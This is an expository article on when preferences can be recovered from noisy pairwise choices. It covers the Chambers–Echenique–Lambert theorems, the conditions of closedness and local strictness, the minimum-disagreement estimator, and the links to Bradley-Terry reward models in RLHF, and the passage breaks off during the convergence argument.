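# Inferring Human Values from Noisy Pairwise Choices: What Preference-Recovery Theorems Guarantee

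## What does it mean to recover a preference from pairwise choices?

In a pairwise choice, a person says which of two options they prefer. Economists collect these choices to study how people weigh risk, money and time, and AI developers use them to train language models to produce replies people like. Nobody observes the preference itself, and the choices are imperfect evidence of it because people misread, get tired and click the wrong button. Preference recovery is the problem of inferring a person's preference from a finite record of their choices.

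Several mathematical results establish when this can succeed. The central ones are in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, *Econometrica*, 2021). The paper gives conditions under which an estimate gets ever closer to the one true preference as the number of choices grows, even when some of the choices are mistakes.

### Preferences, rewards and choice probabilities

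A preference, in this literature, is a relation over a set of options. For any two options x and y, either x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If only the first holds, x is strictly better, written x ≻ y. Chambers and colleagues also require continuity, which means that if x is not at least as good as y, then no option close enough to x is at least as good as any option close enough to y. Without continuity, choices between some options would give no evidence about nearby options, so no finite experiment could approximate the preference. They do not require transitivity (if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z), although most preferences of practical interest have it.

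A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives each option a number. It represents a preference if x's number is at least as high as y's exactly when x is at least as good as y. Many functions can represent the same preference. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 rank three options the same way as rewards of 1, 2 and 300. The recovery theorems are about this ranking, called the reward ordering, which ignores the size of the gaps between rewards.

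Real people do not always choose the option they prefer, so the theory uses a choice probability, the probability that a person shown x and y picks x. Chambers and colleagues place one restriction on it, the better-than-chance condition, which requires the probability to be above one half if x ≻ y. It can be 51% for one pair and 99% for another, and the analyst need not know which pairs have which probabilities. The condition places no restriction on ties.

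### An example with two features

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. Each option is a point in a disc of radius 1, and its two coordinates measure two features, such as how thorough and how cautious a chatbot's reply is. The person's preference is a direction w in the plane, and they prefer x to y when w·x is larger than w·y, where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A person with w = (0.8, 0.6) cares about both features but a little more about thoroughness. For this person, the option (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.46 and the option (0.1, 0.5) scores 0.38, so they prefer the first.

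Doubling w doubles every score but doesn't change which option scores higher, so we can fix the length of w at 1. To learn the preference, we then need to learn only one number, the angle of w, which is about 37° here.

The experimenter draws both options of every pair from a sampling distribution, which here is uniform over the disc. The person errs at random on 20% of pairs, whether the two options are nearly tied or far apart. The preference class, the set of preferences the analyst allows as possible answers, consists of all directions.

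An estimated direction that is φ degrees from the true one gets a share φ/180 of all pairs wrong, so an 18° error gets one pair in ten wrong. This is because whether a person with direction w prefers x to y depends only on the direction of x − y, and all directions are equally likely by the symmetry of the disc.

Chambers and colleagues work out a similar example in which the options are lotteries over a fixed list of prizes. A preference is again a vector of length 1, with one entry per prize, and the lottery with the higher expected utility is better. The flat error rate has a precedent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early and influential experiment on learning from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because they expected people to make mistakes at some constant rate even when the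 better option is obvious. A flat 20% is cruder, since people presumably err more often on close calls, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

### Why identification is not enough

An estimator is any rule, good or bad, that turns a sample of data into an estimate. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) gives the example of an estimator that just reports the first observation. A more sensible rule for the disc is to count how many observed choices each angle contradicts and pick the angle with the lowest count. This is the minimum-disagreement estimator, which Chambers and colleagues call Kemeny-minimizing.

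Before asking whether an estimator works, we have to ask whether any amount of data could determine the preference. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) roughly defines a quantity as identified if we would know it once we knew the whole population from which the data come. For preferences, this means that no two members of the preference class would produce the same distribution of data. The disc example meets this condition because any two different directions disagree on some share of pairs, and on those pairs a person with one direction picks x 80% of the time while a person with the other picks it 20% of the time.

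Identification can easily fail. Suppose the experimenter drew options only from one horizontal line across the disc. All of them would have the same second feature, so the choices would depend only on the sign of w's first coordinate. Directions of 10° and 80° would produce identical data, however many choices were collected. As Lewbel notes, no estimator can be consistent in such a case.

An estimator is consistent if its estimate converges to the truth as the data grow without limit. In the disc, this means that for any tolerance, say one degree, the probability that the estimated angle is within that tolerance of the true angle approaches 1. Consistency requires identification, but an estimator can be inconsistent for several reasons even when the preference is identified.

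Recovery can fail simply because the estimator is bad. For example, an estimator might use only the first comparison and guess that w points from the rejected option towards the chosen one. This guess is off by 45° on average when the person chose correctly and by 135° when they erred, which makes 63° overall. Further comparisons do not improve it, because the estimator ignores them.

Observations can also become less informative as they accumulate. *Topics in Econometrics* (Pua, 2016) presents an example from Gabrielsen (1978) in which observation number i equals βρⁱ plus random noise, where ρ is a known fraction and β is unknown. Knowing the true mean of any single observation would reveal β, so β is identified. But the signal shrinks with each observation. If ρ is one half, all the observations after the first together add at most a third as much information as the first. The maximum-likelihood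 estimate (the value of β that makes the data most probable) converges, but to a value that differs from β by a random amount. This error depends mostly on the noise in the first few observations, and further data never remove it.

The failure that matters most for preferences is different, because it happens with a sensible-looking estimator, unlimited informative data and no errors at all. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the person always choose the larger. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, observe that if the questions never involve 0 or 1 themselves, then after any finite number of them there is still a preference that fits every answer and yet ranks 0 strictly above 1. Things get worse. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to “Recovering Preferences from Finite Data”*, allow every transitive preference that satisfies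 local strictness, the property that near any pair with x at least as good as y there is a pair in which the first option is strictly better. They then build estimates as follows:

1. List the numbers that have come up in questions so far, in increasing order.
2. Give each of them a reward between −½ and +½ that agrees with the person's choices.
3. Between each number and the next, insert a peak of +1 a third of the way along and a trough of −1 two thirds of the way along.
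4. Join everything up with straight lines.

The resulting reward function fits every observed choice. It is never flat, so the preference it represents is locally strict and belongs to the class. But as the questions fill up the interval, the peaks and troughs crowd together, until every option has both a peak and a trough close to it. The estimated preferences therefore converge to complete indifference between all options, whatever the person's true preference was.

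The true preference is still identified, because only one preference in the class would fit the answers for every pair from a set of numbers that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. But that would take infinitely many answers, and any finite set of them is fit equally well by preferences very far from the true one.

Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, describe estimation in general as an inverse problem, which means reasoning back from effects to causes. An inverse problem is solvable only if a solution exists, is unique, and is stable, meaning that a small change in the data changes the answer only slightly. Identification establishes uniqueness but not stability. With finite data, the observed frequencies are always slightly off, so if the problem is unstable, the estimate can be far from the correct answer even though that answer is unique.

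Restricting the preference class solves this problem. In the disc, preferences cannot have peaks and troughs because each is a direction set by a single angle, and directions can converge only to another direction. Chambers and colleagues show that, for much richer classes, a suitable restriction and conditions on sampling make the minimum-disagreement estimator consistent when choices contain errors.

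### How reward models use comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of pairwise choices in AI. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human comparisons between pairs of outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives any output a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the outputs were one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and between 30 minutes and five hours of human judgement per task was enough to learn most of the tasks. For language models, the reward model is typically itself a language model, with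 its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that number as a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the prompt and the reply. The disc example has the same form, but with two features, whereas a mid-sized language model has 4,096. In practice, training also changes the features along with the weights.

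To fit the scores, developers need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If r(x) is the reward of x, then

P(x chosen over y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

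The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. A difference of 0 gives a choice probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training then looks for rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison in which a person chose c and rejected d, the loss is

−log P(c chosen over d) = log(1 + e^−(r(c) − r(d))),

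and the training procedure minimises its average over the data set. If the reward model scores c two points above d, the loss is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by two points, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive.

These formulas depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice probability and no loss. In the language of the previous section, the level of the reward is not identified, and analysts usually fix it by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero. People normally compare replies to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that in this case adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Same-prompt comparisons alone therefore can't establish whether a reply that scores 3 on one question is better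 than a reply that scores 2 on another.

Doubling all the rewards keeps their order but raises a choice probability of 73% to 88%. So a Bradley-Terry fit uses choice frequencies to estimate the reward gaps between options as well as their order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers don't need the gaps if their purpose is to pick the best reply. They propose order consistency as the goal instead, which means that a reward model should rank replies in the same order as the true reward. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this goal.

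The person in the disc example does not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a choice probability of 80% corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.39. If x beats y by that much and y beats z by that much, then x beats z by about 2.77, and the person should pick x over z 94% of the time. They pick it only 80% of the time, as with every other pair, so no reward function fits these choice probabilities. This mismatch between the model assumed in estimation and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. The person still satisfies the better-than-chance condition.

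### Three questions to keep apart

"Recovering human values from choices" can refer to at least three questions, and people can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

One question is whether we recover the ordering, which in the disc means whether the estimated angle approaches the angle of w as comparisons accumulate. The recovery theorems directly address this statistical question.

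Another question is whose ordering it is. The disc example has one person with one w, whereas a data set for a reward model usually pools many people's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula can describe either case. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each annotator always answers the same way, according to the true reward plus a personal bias, so that the only randomness is in which annotator gets the question. They note that it can also be derived from randomness in the individual comparison. A choice probability of 73% might therefore describe one person who wavers, or a population in which 73% firmly prefer x and 27% firmly prefer y. Calling the minority's choices "errors" is reasonable if one person is wavering, but much harder to defend if people firmly disagree.

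An ordering is enough for some decisions but not all. An AI system that knew the angle of w exactly could pick the better of any two points in the disc. But it could not tell from the angle alone whether this person would prefer a middling option for certain or a coin flip between the best and the worst, because that depends on how much more the person values one option than another, which the ordering leaves out.

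## When do error-free choices determine one preference?

Suppose for now that the person never errs, so that if x ≻ y they always pick x. They must pick exactly one option from each pair, even if they are indifferent between the two. So when they pick x over y, the analyst can conclude only that x is at least as good as y for them, written x ≽ y, and not that x ≻ y.

Chambers and colleagues prove, in Theorem 1 of their 2021 paper, that error-free choices single out one preference if three conditions hold, concerning the options, the preference class and the questions. Conditions are needed because a person who is indifferent between all options could give any answers, so total indifference fits every possible data set. Economists call the underlying limitation partial observability, and have been familiar with it since Afriat's 1967 work on consumer demand.

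### The three conditions

The set of options, X, must be locally compact, separable and completely metrizable. This means we can define a distance between options such that some countable list of options comes arbitrarily close to every option, every sequence whose terms all get arbitrarily close to one another converges to an option, and each option has a compact region around it. (A region is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in it.) The disc and the usual spaces of lotteries and of bundles of goods meet this condition. Spaces with infinitely many independent features can fail it.

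The preference class, P, must be a closed set of locally strict preferences. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x ≽ y, there are pairs (x′, y′) arbitrarily close to (x, y) with x′ ≻ y′. A small change to the options can therefore break any tie, in either direction. This condition, from Border and Segal (1994), excludes "thick" indifference curves, where a whole region of options is equally good.

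Every direction in the disc gives a locally strict preference. If w·x ≥ w·y, moving x slightly towards w and y slightly towards −w keeps both inside the disc and makes x score strictly higher than y. The preference of a person who doesn't notice differences in score below 0.1 is not locally strict, because when x and y have equal scores, all the pairs near (x, y) are ties too. The theorem does not cover such people, who surely exist. If they settle their ties in favour of the higher score, their choices are identical to those of someone with no threshold, so no amount of data could distinguish the two. A preference over a finite list of options cannot be locally strict either, because x ≽ x and x has no near neighbours.

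"Closed" means that if a sequence of preferences in P converges, its limit is also in P. Most of the difficulty lies in this condition.

Finally, the experiments have to be exhaustive. The analyst asks a growing list of questions, keeping all the old ones, and the list must satisfy two requirements:

1. The options that appear in it are dense in X, which means that they come arbitrarily close to every option.
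2. Any two options that appear in it eventually appear together in one question.

We can construct such a list of comparisons by taking a countable dense set of options z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and comparing each new option with all the earlier ones. The first 100 options require 4,950 questions.

The second requirement is necessary because even dense options can be paired in uninformative ways. If the analyst used options from all over the disc but only paired options with the same value of the second feature, directions of 10° and 80° would again produce identical data.

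### What it means for preferences to converge

An estimated angle converges to the true angle in the obvious way. For preferences that no short list of numbers describes, Chambers and colleagues use a standard notion called closed convergence. A sequence of preferences ≽₁, ≽₂, … converges to ≽* if two things hold:

1. Whenever x ≽* y, there are pairs (xₙ, yₙ) that converge to (x, y) and satisfy xₙ ≽ₙ yₙ.
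2. Whenever pairs with xₙ ≽ₙ yₙ, for infinitely many n, converge to a pair (x, y), then x ≽* y.

In practice, this means that similar preferences lead to similar choices from similar pairs. If x ≻* y, then from some n onwards ≽ₙ ranks every option close enough to x strictly above every option close enough to y. Otherwise, for infinitely many n, there would be options xₙ and yₙ with yₙ ≽ₙ xₙ that converge to x and y. The second requirement would then give y ≽* x, which contradicts x ≻* y.

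A preference can be represented as the set of all pairs (x, y) with x ≽ y. If X is compact, two preferences are within ε of each other when every pair in either set lies within ε of a pair in the other. Total indifference is the set of all pairs, so a preference is close to it when every pair (x, y) lies near some pair in the preference's set. This can happen even if the preference has no ties between different options from the experiment.

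Under this notion of convergence, if the limiting preference ranks x strictly above y, the estimates eventually do too. But estimates that all rank x strictly above y can converge to a preference in which the two are tied.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 applies when, after any number n of questions, at least one preference in P fits all the answers so far. The analyst picks any such preference and calls it ≽ₙ. If the three conditions hold, ≽ₙ converges to a preference ≽* in P, and this limit is the same whichever fitting preferences the analyst picked. If the person has a true preference in P and always chooses in line with it, ≽* is that preference.

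The proof uses Pₙ, the set of preferences in P that fit the first n answers. In the disc, a choice of c over d fits the directions w with w·(c − d) ≥ 0, which form a half-circle. The person in the running example has a direction of about 37°. They first pick (0.5, 0.1) over (0.1, 0.5), which fits the directions from −135° to 45°. They then pick (0, 0.5), which scores 0.30, over (0.3, 0), which scores 0.24. This second choice fits the directions from about 31° to 211°, so only the directions between about 31° and 45° fit both answers.

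In general, the argument has three steps.

**At least one preference is consistent with every answer.** The sets Pₙ are nested because a new answer can only eliminate preferences. Each Pₙ is closed because if every preference in a convergent sequence has c ≽ d, so does the limit. P is a closed subset of the set of all continuous relations on X, which is compact under closed convergence, so P and every Pₙ are compact. Nested, non-empty compact sets have a member in common. This can fail without compactness. For example, the intervals of numbers strictly between 0 and 1/n are nested and non-empty, but no number belongs to all of them.

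**At most one preference is consistent with every answer.** Chambers and colleagues prove this as Lemma 1. Suppose two different preferences, A and B, were both consistent with every answer. Since they differ, they rank some pair differently, say with x at least as good as y according to A and y strictly better than x according to B. By continuity, B also ranks every option near y above every option near x. By local strictness, A ranks some x′ near x strictly above some y′ near y. A and B therefore strictly disagree about x′ and y′, and by continuity they strictly disagree about all pairs close to that one. Because the options in the questions are dense, one of those pairs consists of two options, a and b, that the analyst used. Because the experiments are exhaustive, the analyst eventually asked about a and b. Whichever option the person picked, the answer contradicted either A or B, so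 they cannot both be consistent with every answer.

A single choice never rules out a tie, but the proof gets around this partial observability. If two locally strict preferences differ, they strictly disagree about some question on the list, and any answer to that question eliminates one of them.

**Every sequence of survivors converges to ≽*.** If some sequence did not, infinitely many of its terms would lie at least some fixed distance from ≽*. By compactness, a subsequence of those terms would converge to a preference other than ≽*. That limit would belong to every Pₙ, which the previous step rules out.

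So the analyst can pick any preference that fits the choices. In the disc, the arc of directions that fit shrinks to a point, so any direction in it will do. In an earlier version of the paper, Chambers and colleagues show a related result for monotone preferences, which respect some agreed ranking of options. Either no such preference fits after some finite number of questions, or the greatest distance between any two that fit shrinks to zero as the questions continue.

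If the person's preference is continuous and locally strict but lies outside P, error-free choices will eventually reveal that P is the wrong preference class. In the disc, for example, the person might like thoroughness and caution to be in balance, so that no single direction describes what they want. By Lemma 1, no direction can fit all of their answers, so by compactness some finite number of questions rules out every direction. This test is unreliable when people err, because a few mistakes can eliminate every direction in the disc even if the person's preference is one of them.

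The theorem also doesn't assume that a true preference exists. Some economists think a person has a preference and uses it to choose, whereas others think that preferences are just choices, and that it is meaningless to talk about a preference between options the person never faces. Theorem 1 is useful on either view, because if the answers keep fitting some member of P, they determine one preference over all of X, including the options that never came up.

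### Why the class must be closed

Chambers and colleagues show what happens without closedness in a small example. The options are again the numbers from 0 to 1, with larger numbers preferred, and P contains all locally strict preferences. For each whole number k from 2 upwards, let uₖ be the utility function that starts at 1 when x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1/k, and then rises in a straight line back to 1 at x = 1:

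uₖ(x) = 1 − kx for x ≤ 1/k, and uₖ(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for x > 1/k.

Suppose that no question involves option 0, which exhaustive experiments allow. After finitely many questions, once 1/k is below the smallest option used so far, all the options used lie on the rising part of uₖ, so uₖ fits every answer. For example, if the analyst has asked about 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, u₂₅ gives them utilities of about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.79, in the right order. But u₂₅ gives option 0, which the person likes least, a utility of 1.

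More questions will eliminate u₂₅, but the analyst can then move on to a larger k. As k grows, the preferences converge to a limit that ranks all the positive numbers correctly but wrongly ties 0 with everything. The tie arises because uₖ takes every value between 1 and 0 on the interval from 0 to 1/k, so for any option y strictly between 0 and 1, some options very close to 0 are better than y and others are worse.

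The limit is also not locally strict, because 0 ≽ 0.9 but no option near 0 is strictly better than any option near 0.9. So a sequence of preferences in P converges to a limit outside P. P is therefore not compact, and the proof fails at its first step, which requires compactness.

The zigzag preferences of the previous section are a much worse case, because they fit every answer and yet converge to total indifference. Chambers and colleagues prove in the paper's supplement that such preferences exist for any exhaustive set of experiments, including sets with questions about 0. Local strictness rules out total indifference as an estimate, but unless the class is closed, the estimates can still converge to it.

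This problem would remain even if the analyst recorded ties, so partial observability does not explain it. In the earlier version of the paper, Chambers and colleagues let the analyst see when the person is indifferent, and require estimates to reproduce every strict preference and every tie. For options with any finite number of features, each ranging over an interval, some continuous preferences still meet this stricter test and converge to total indifference.

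With infinitely many answers, the analyst would not need a closed class. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that if the analyst knew the person's whole preference, ties included, over a dense set of options, continuity alone would determine the rest, at least if X is connected (all in one piece). It also shows that even when preferences converge, the utility functions representing them can fail to converge to one that represents the limiting preference.

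In both examples so far, the utility functions get steeper without limit, which may suggest that a cap on steepness would make any class closed. It would not. Let the options be the numbers from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, and let

uₙ(x) = −(x + 2)² + 1/n on the left piece, and uₙ(x) = (x − 2)² − 1/n on the right piece.

The left piece is a hill whose top, at −2, has height 1/n, and the right piece is a valley whose bottom, at 2, has height −1/n. Each uₙ gives a locally strict preference with −2 ≻ 2. In the limit both heights are 0, so −2 and 2 are tied. Every option near −2 then has height 0 or below, and every option near 2 has height 0 or above. No small change to the two options can make the first strictly better than the second, so local strictness fails at this one pair. The slopes of uₙ never exceed 2.

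### Which classes qualify

Chambers and colleagues give two general recipes for a class that works.

The first starts from utility functions. If a set of continuous utility functions is compact, and every preference they represent is locally strict, then the preferences form a closed class. Expected utility is the main case. With d prizes, a list of utilities v₁, …, v_d represents a preference over lotteries, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Chambers and colleagues leave out total indifference and scale each list so that its entries sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. The scaled lists form a closed and bounded set, so it is compact. Without the scaling, the analyst could halve the utilities again and again, and the utility functions would approach a constant even though the preference never changed. In the disc, fixing the length of w at 1 prevents the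 same problem.

For classes like these, the questions do not have to cover the whole of X. Choices between lotteries in a small convex region with nonempty interior can determine the preference over all lotteries. In the disc, options within 0.1 of the centre are enough, because only the direction of x − y matters. The same method works for people who have their own beliefs about how likely different events are (subjective expected utility), and for people who discount future consumption, provided the discount factors and the value of extra consumption stay within fixed bounds.

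The other approach is to assume monotonicity, which requires some options to be better than others for everyone, as when one bundle contains more of every good. Suppose that thoroughness and caution can take any positive values and that everyone prefers more of both. If a person picks a reply at (0.6, 0.4) over one at (0.3, 0.5), then every reply with more of both features than the first is strictly better for that person than every reply with less of both than the second. One answer therefore determines the preference for a whole region of pairs, and utility cannot have peaks and troughs between the options in the experiment. The analyst doesn't need a formula for how the person trades off the two features, and the indifference curves can take many shapes.

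For this method to work, the agreed ranking must still hold after small changes to the options, and every option must have better and worse options arbitrarily close to it. Bundles of goods, lotteries over sums of money and menus of lotteries all meet these conditions. Chambers and colleagues show in the earlier version that less is needed if the analyst can record ties. For bundles of goods and monetary lotteries, it is then enough that more is never worse.

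Assuming a larger class of preferences than necessary does no harm in the limit. If a person discounts the future exponentially but the analyst assumes only monotonicity, the estimates still converge to exponential discounting. This is an advantage over fitting a specific formula, which may be wrong. But monotonicity depends on an agreed ranking of the outcomes. Chambers and colleagues give the example of lotteries over places at different schools, where it would be unreasonable to assume that all families rank the schools alike. Expected utility is a safer assumption in such cases because it doesn't require agreement about which schools are better.

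### Transitive estimates with an intransitive limit

The class of all monotone and transitive preferences is not closed, which complicates the natural choice of using it as P. Grodal's (1974) counterexample concerns a preference over two goods in which a band of indifference curves passes through the point m = (½, ½).

One way to build such a preference is to give each option near the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, other than those with x₁ = ½, the number

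s = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) / |x₁ − ½|.

Options with the same s lie on one indifference curve, a higher s is better, and the curves with s between −½ and ½ all meet at m. The option (0.9, 0.2) has s = 0.25 and the option (0.8, 0.15) has s of about −0.17, so both lie on curves through m, and the person is indifferent between m and either one. But the first option contains more of both goods and is strictly better than the second, so indifference is not transitive.

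Now suppose that no question involves m. After any finite number of questions, some small ball around m contains none of the options used. We can redraw the curves inside this ball so that they pass each other without meeting, which gives a transitive preference that fits all the answers. As the questions close in on m, the ball shrinks and these transitive preferences converge to Grodal's intransitive one.

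Chambers and colleagues note that strict preference stays transitive in the limit, so if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Transitivity can fail only when ties are involved, and a person with such a preference can still find a best option in any compact set. If the person has a transitive true preference in a class that meets the theorem's conditions, the estimates converge to it, so the limit is transitive. Grodal's example matters to an analyst who doesn't want to assume that the true preference is transitive and hopes to infer it from the fact that every estimate so far has been transitive.

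Chambers and colleagues offer two remedies. One enlarges the class by requiring only a weaker form of transitivity they call Grodal-transitivity: if x ≽ y, y ≻ z and z ≽ w, then x ≽ w. Monotone preferences with this property form a closed class, and under the conditions above they are all locally strict, so Theorem 1 applies.

The other remedy is to shrink the class by requiring each extra unit of a good to raise utility by at least a and at most b. The upper bound excludes Grodal's example because the curves through m have different utilities but come arbitrarily close together near m, so utility would have to change arbitrarily fast there. The lower bound keeps every preference locally strict. With both bounds, the utility functions form a compact set, and any limit of the estimates is transitive. However, the analyst has to choose a and b in advance, and the class excludes anyone whose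 tastes change more sharply than b allows.

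## Why does the ranking with the fewest disagreements converge when choices contain errors?

Theorem 1 applies only while some preference in the class fits every answer, and a few mistakes may rule them all out. The person in the disc errs on 20% of pairs, so they have about a 1% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake. For this case, Chambers and colleagues pick the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. In Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper, they prove that it converges to the true preference if, in every pair, the person is more likely to pick the better option than the worse one.

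### The statistical model

The questions here are random, whereas in Theorem 1 the analyst designs them. For each question, the analyst draws two options independently from a sampling distribution λ, regardless of earlier answers. A person with preference ≽* picks x over y with probability q(x, y), and y over x with probability q(y, x) = 1 − q(x, y). Mistakes on different questions are independent.

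The class P must still be a closed set of locally strict preferences, and ≽* must belong to it. Theorem 2 adds three assumptions:

1. The sampling distribution has full support, which means that it gives every open region of X a positive probability.
2. For every preference in P, the probability of drawing a tied pair is zero.
3. If x ≻* y, then q(x, y) > ½.

Full support serves the same purpose as the exhaustive questions in Theorem 1, because random draws from such a distribution eventually reach every part of X.

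The second assumption is there because the model doesn't restrict how people choose between two tied options, so those answers may reveal nothing. In the disc, two options are tied only if x − y is exactly perpendicular to w, which has probability zero. The assumption also means that no single option can have positive probability, because the analyst could then draw it twice, and every option is tied with itself. The same question therefore never comes up twice, so the model doesn't have to specify whether a person would repeat their answer.

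The third assumption is the better-than-chance condition. It sets no minimum margin, so q(x, y) can be arbitrarily close to ½ for pairs that are nearly tied. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers and colleagues make the stronger assumption that q stays above ½ by some fixed amount for all strictly ranked pairs. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model can meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one, because their choice probabilities approach ½ as two rewards get closer.

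*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people who face the same choice between risky options again make the same choice about 75–85% of the time on average. This consistency is not the same as accuracy, because someone can make the same mistake twice. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, those figures would correspond to an error rate of roughly 8–15%. The person in the disc, with an error rate of 20%, would repeat their answer only 68% of the time, which is below these averages.

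### Counting disagreements

After n questions, let Rₙ be the set of pairs (x, y) in which the person chose x over y. The minimum-disagreement estimator is

≽ₙ ∈ argmin { dₙ(≽, Rₙ) : ≽ in P }, where dₙ(≽, Rₙ) = (1/n) · |Rₙ \ ≽|.

The set Rₙ \ ≽ contains the choices that ≽ contradicts, meaning those where ≽ ranks the rejected option strictly above the chosen one. So dₙ is the share of choices that ≽ contradicts. The estimate is a preference with the lowest share, and if several tie, the analyst can pick any of them.

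Here are five choices by the person in the disc, whose true direction is about 37°. The first two are from the previous section, and the third is a mistake.

| Chosen | Rejected | Directions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) | −135° to 45° |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.3, 0) | 31° to 211° |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 101° to 281° |
| (0.2, 0.7) | (0.1, −0.3) | −6° to 174° |
| (0.4, −0.2) | (−0.3, −0.1) | −98° to 82° |

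No direction fits all five choices. Directions between 31° and 45° contradict only the third choice, and every direction outside that arc contradicts at least two. The estimator therefore returns a direction in that arc, which also contains the true direction. After the first three choices, three separate arcs were tied with one contradiction each, and it took two more choices to break the tie.

The estimator's other name comes from the Kemeny distance between two relations, which counts the ordered pairs that are in one relation but not the other. A contradicted choice adds two to this count, because (x, y) is only in Rₙ and (y, x) is only in ≽. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as minimising the number of contradicted choices.

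A tie never counts as a contradiction. Total indifference would therefore always minimize the number of contradictions if P included it. This is one reason the preferences in P must be locally strict.

The analyst can compute dₙ from the choices and the class P alone, without knowing how often the person errs, which pairs they most often get wrong, or what λ is. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model requires a stronger assumption about the form of the errors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, the fitted model recovers the choice probabilities if they have the Bradley-Terry form, and otherwise gives the closest approximation to them within the model.

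For preferences like those in the disc, the idea is much older. Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, chooses the weights that correctly predict the most yes-or-no outcomes. *Some Useful Asymptotic Theory*, a set of econometrics lecture notes by Shi, presents it with a model in which, in our notation, the person picks x when w·(x − y) + ε ≥ 0, where ε is random noise with a median of zero for every pair. Because the median is zero, the sum is positive more than half the time whenever w·(x − y) is positive, which is the better-than-chance condition again. Theorem 2 extends the approach to preferences that a short list of weights can't describe.

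### Why the true preference agrees best on average

The expected agreement of a preference is the probability that it agrees with the person's choice from a randomly drawn pair. Recall that in the disc, a direction φ radians from the truth disagrees with it on a share φ/π of all pairs. Such a direction agrees with the person's choice 80% of the time on the pairs it ranks correctly and 20% of the time on the others, so its expected agreement is

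0.8 · (1 − φ/π) + 0.2 · φ/π = 0.8 − 0.6φ/π.

On average, the true direction agrees with 80% of choices, a direction 30° away agrees with 70%, one 90° away with 50%, and the opposite direction with 20%. The true direction therefore contradicts one choice in five, but every other direction contradicts more.

The general proof looks at one pair at a time. Take a pair with x ≻* y. A preference that also ranks x above y has the same chance as ≽* of agreeing with the choice, q(x, y). A preference that ranks y above x has only the chance q(y, x). Swapping the pair therefore loses q(x, y) − q(y, x), which is positive by the better-than-chance condition. Write A(≽) for the expected agreement of ≽, label the truly better option of each random pair x, and let D = 1 if ≽ ranks y above x and D = 0 otherwise. Then

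A(≽*) − A(≽) = E[ (q(x, y) − q(y, x)) · D ].

In the disc the loss on each swapped pair is 0.6 and D equals 1 with probability φ/π, which gives the formula above.

No swap can increase expected agreement, but we still need to show that the total loss is positive. The loss would be zero if the swapped pairs had probability zero. For example, random sampling could not distinguish two preferences that differ only at a single point. Local strictness rules this out because, as in the proof of Theorem 1, any two different preferences in P strictly disagree about a whole region of pairs. Full support gives that region positive probability, so ≽* has strictly higher expected agreement than any other preference in P.

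The argument doesn't depend on how error rates compare across pairs, so they can be very uneven. Suppose the person finds caution hard to judge and errs on 40% of the pairs that differ more in caution than in thoroughness, but on only 10% of the rest. The expected agreement of the true direction, 37°, is then 75%. It falls to about 64% at 67°, but only to about 72% at 7°, which is equally far from the truth on the other side. The curve still peaks at 37°, but it is lopsided because turning w towards 7° swaps only pairs on which the person's answers were close to a coin flip.

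Identification alone would not have been enough for this step. Newey and McFadden (1994) note in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* that, for estimators that maximise a score, identification is necessary but generally not sufficient for the expected score to have a unique maximum at the truth. For instance, if we knew that a person picked the worse option in 80% of all pairs, their choices would identify w, but the minimum-disagreement estimator would converge to −w.

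### From expected to observed agreement

The analyst observes only the share of the n choices that agree with each preference, which is 1 − dₙ, and not the expected agreement. For any preference fixed in advance, this share converges to the expected agreement as n grows, by the law of large numbers. With 1,000 comparisons, for example, the share that agrees with the true preference has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

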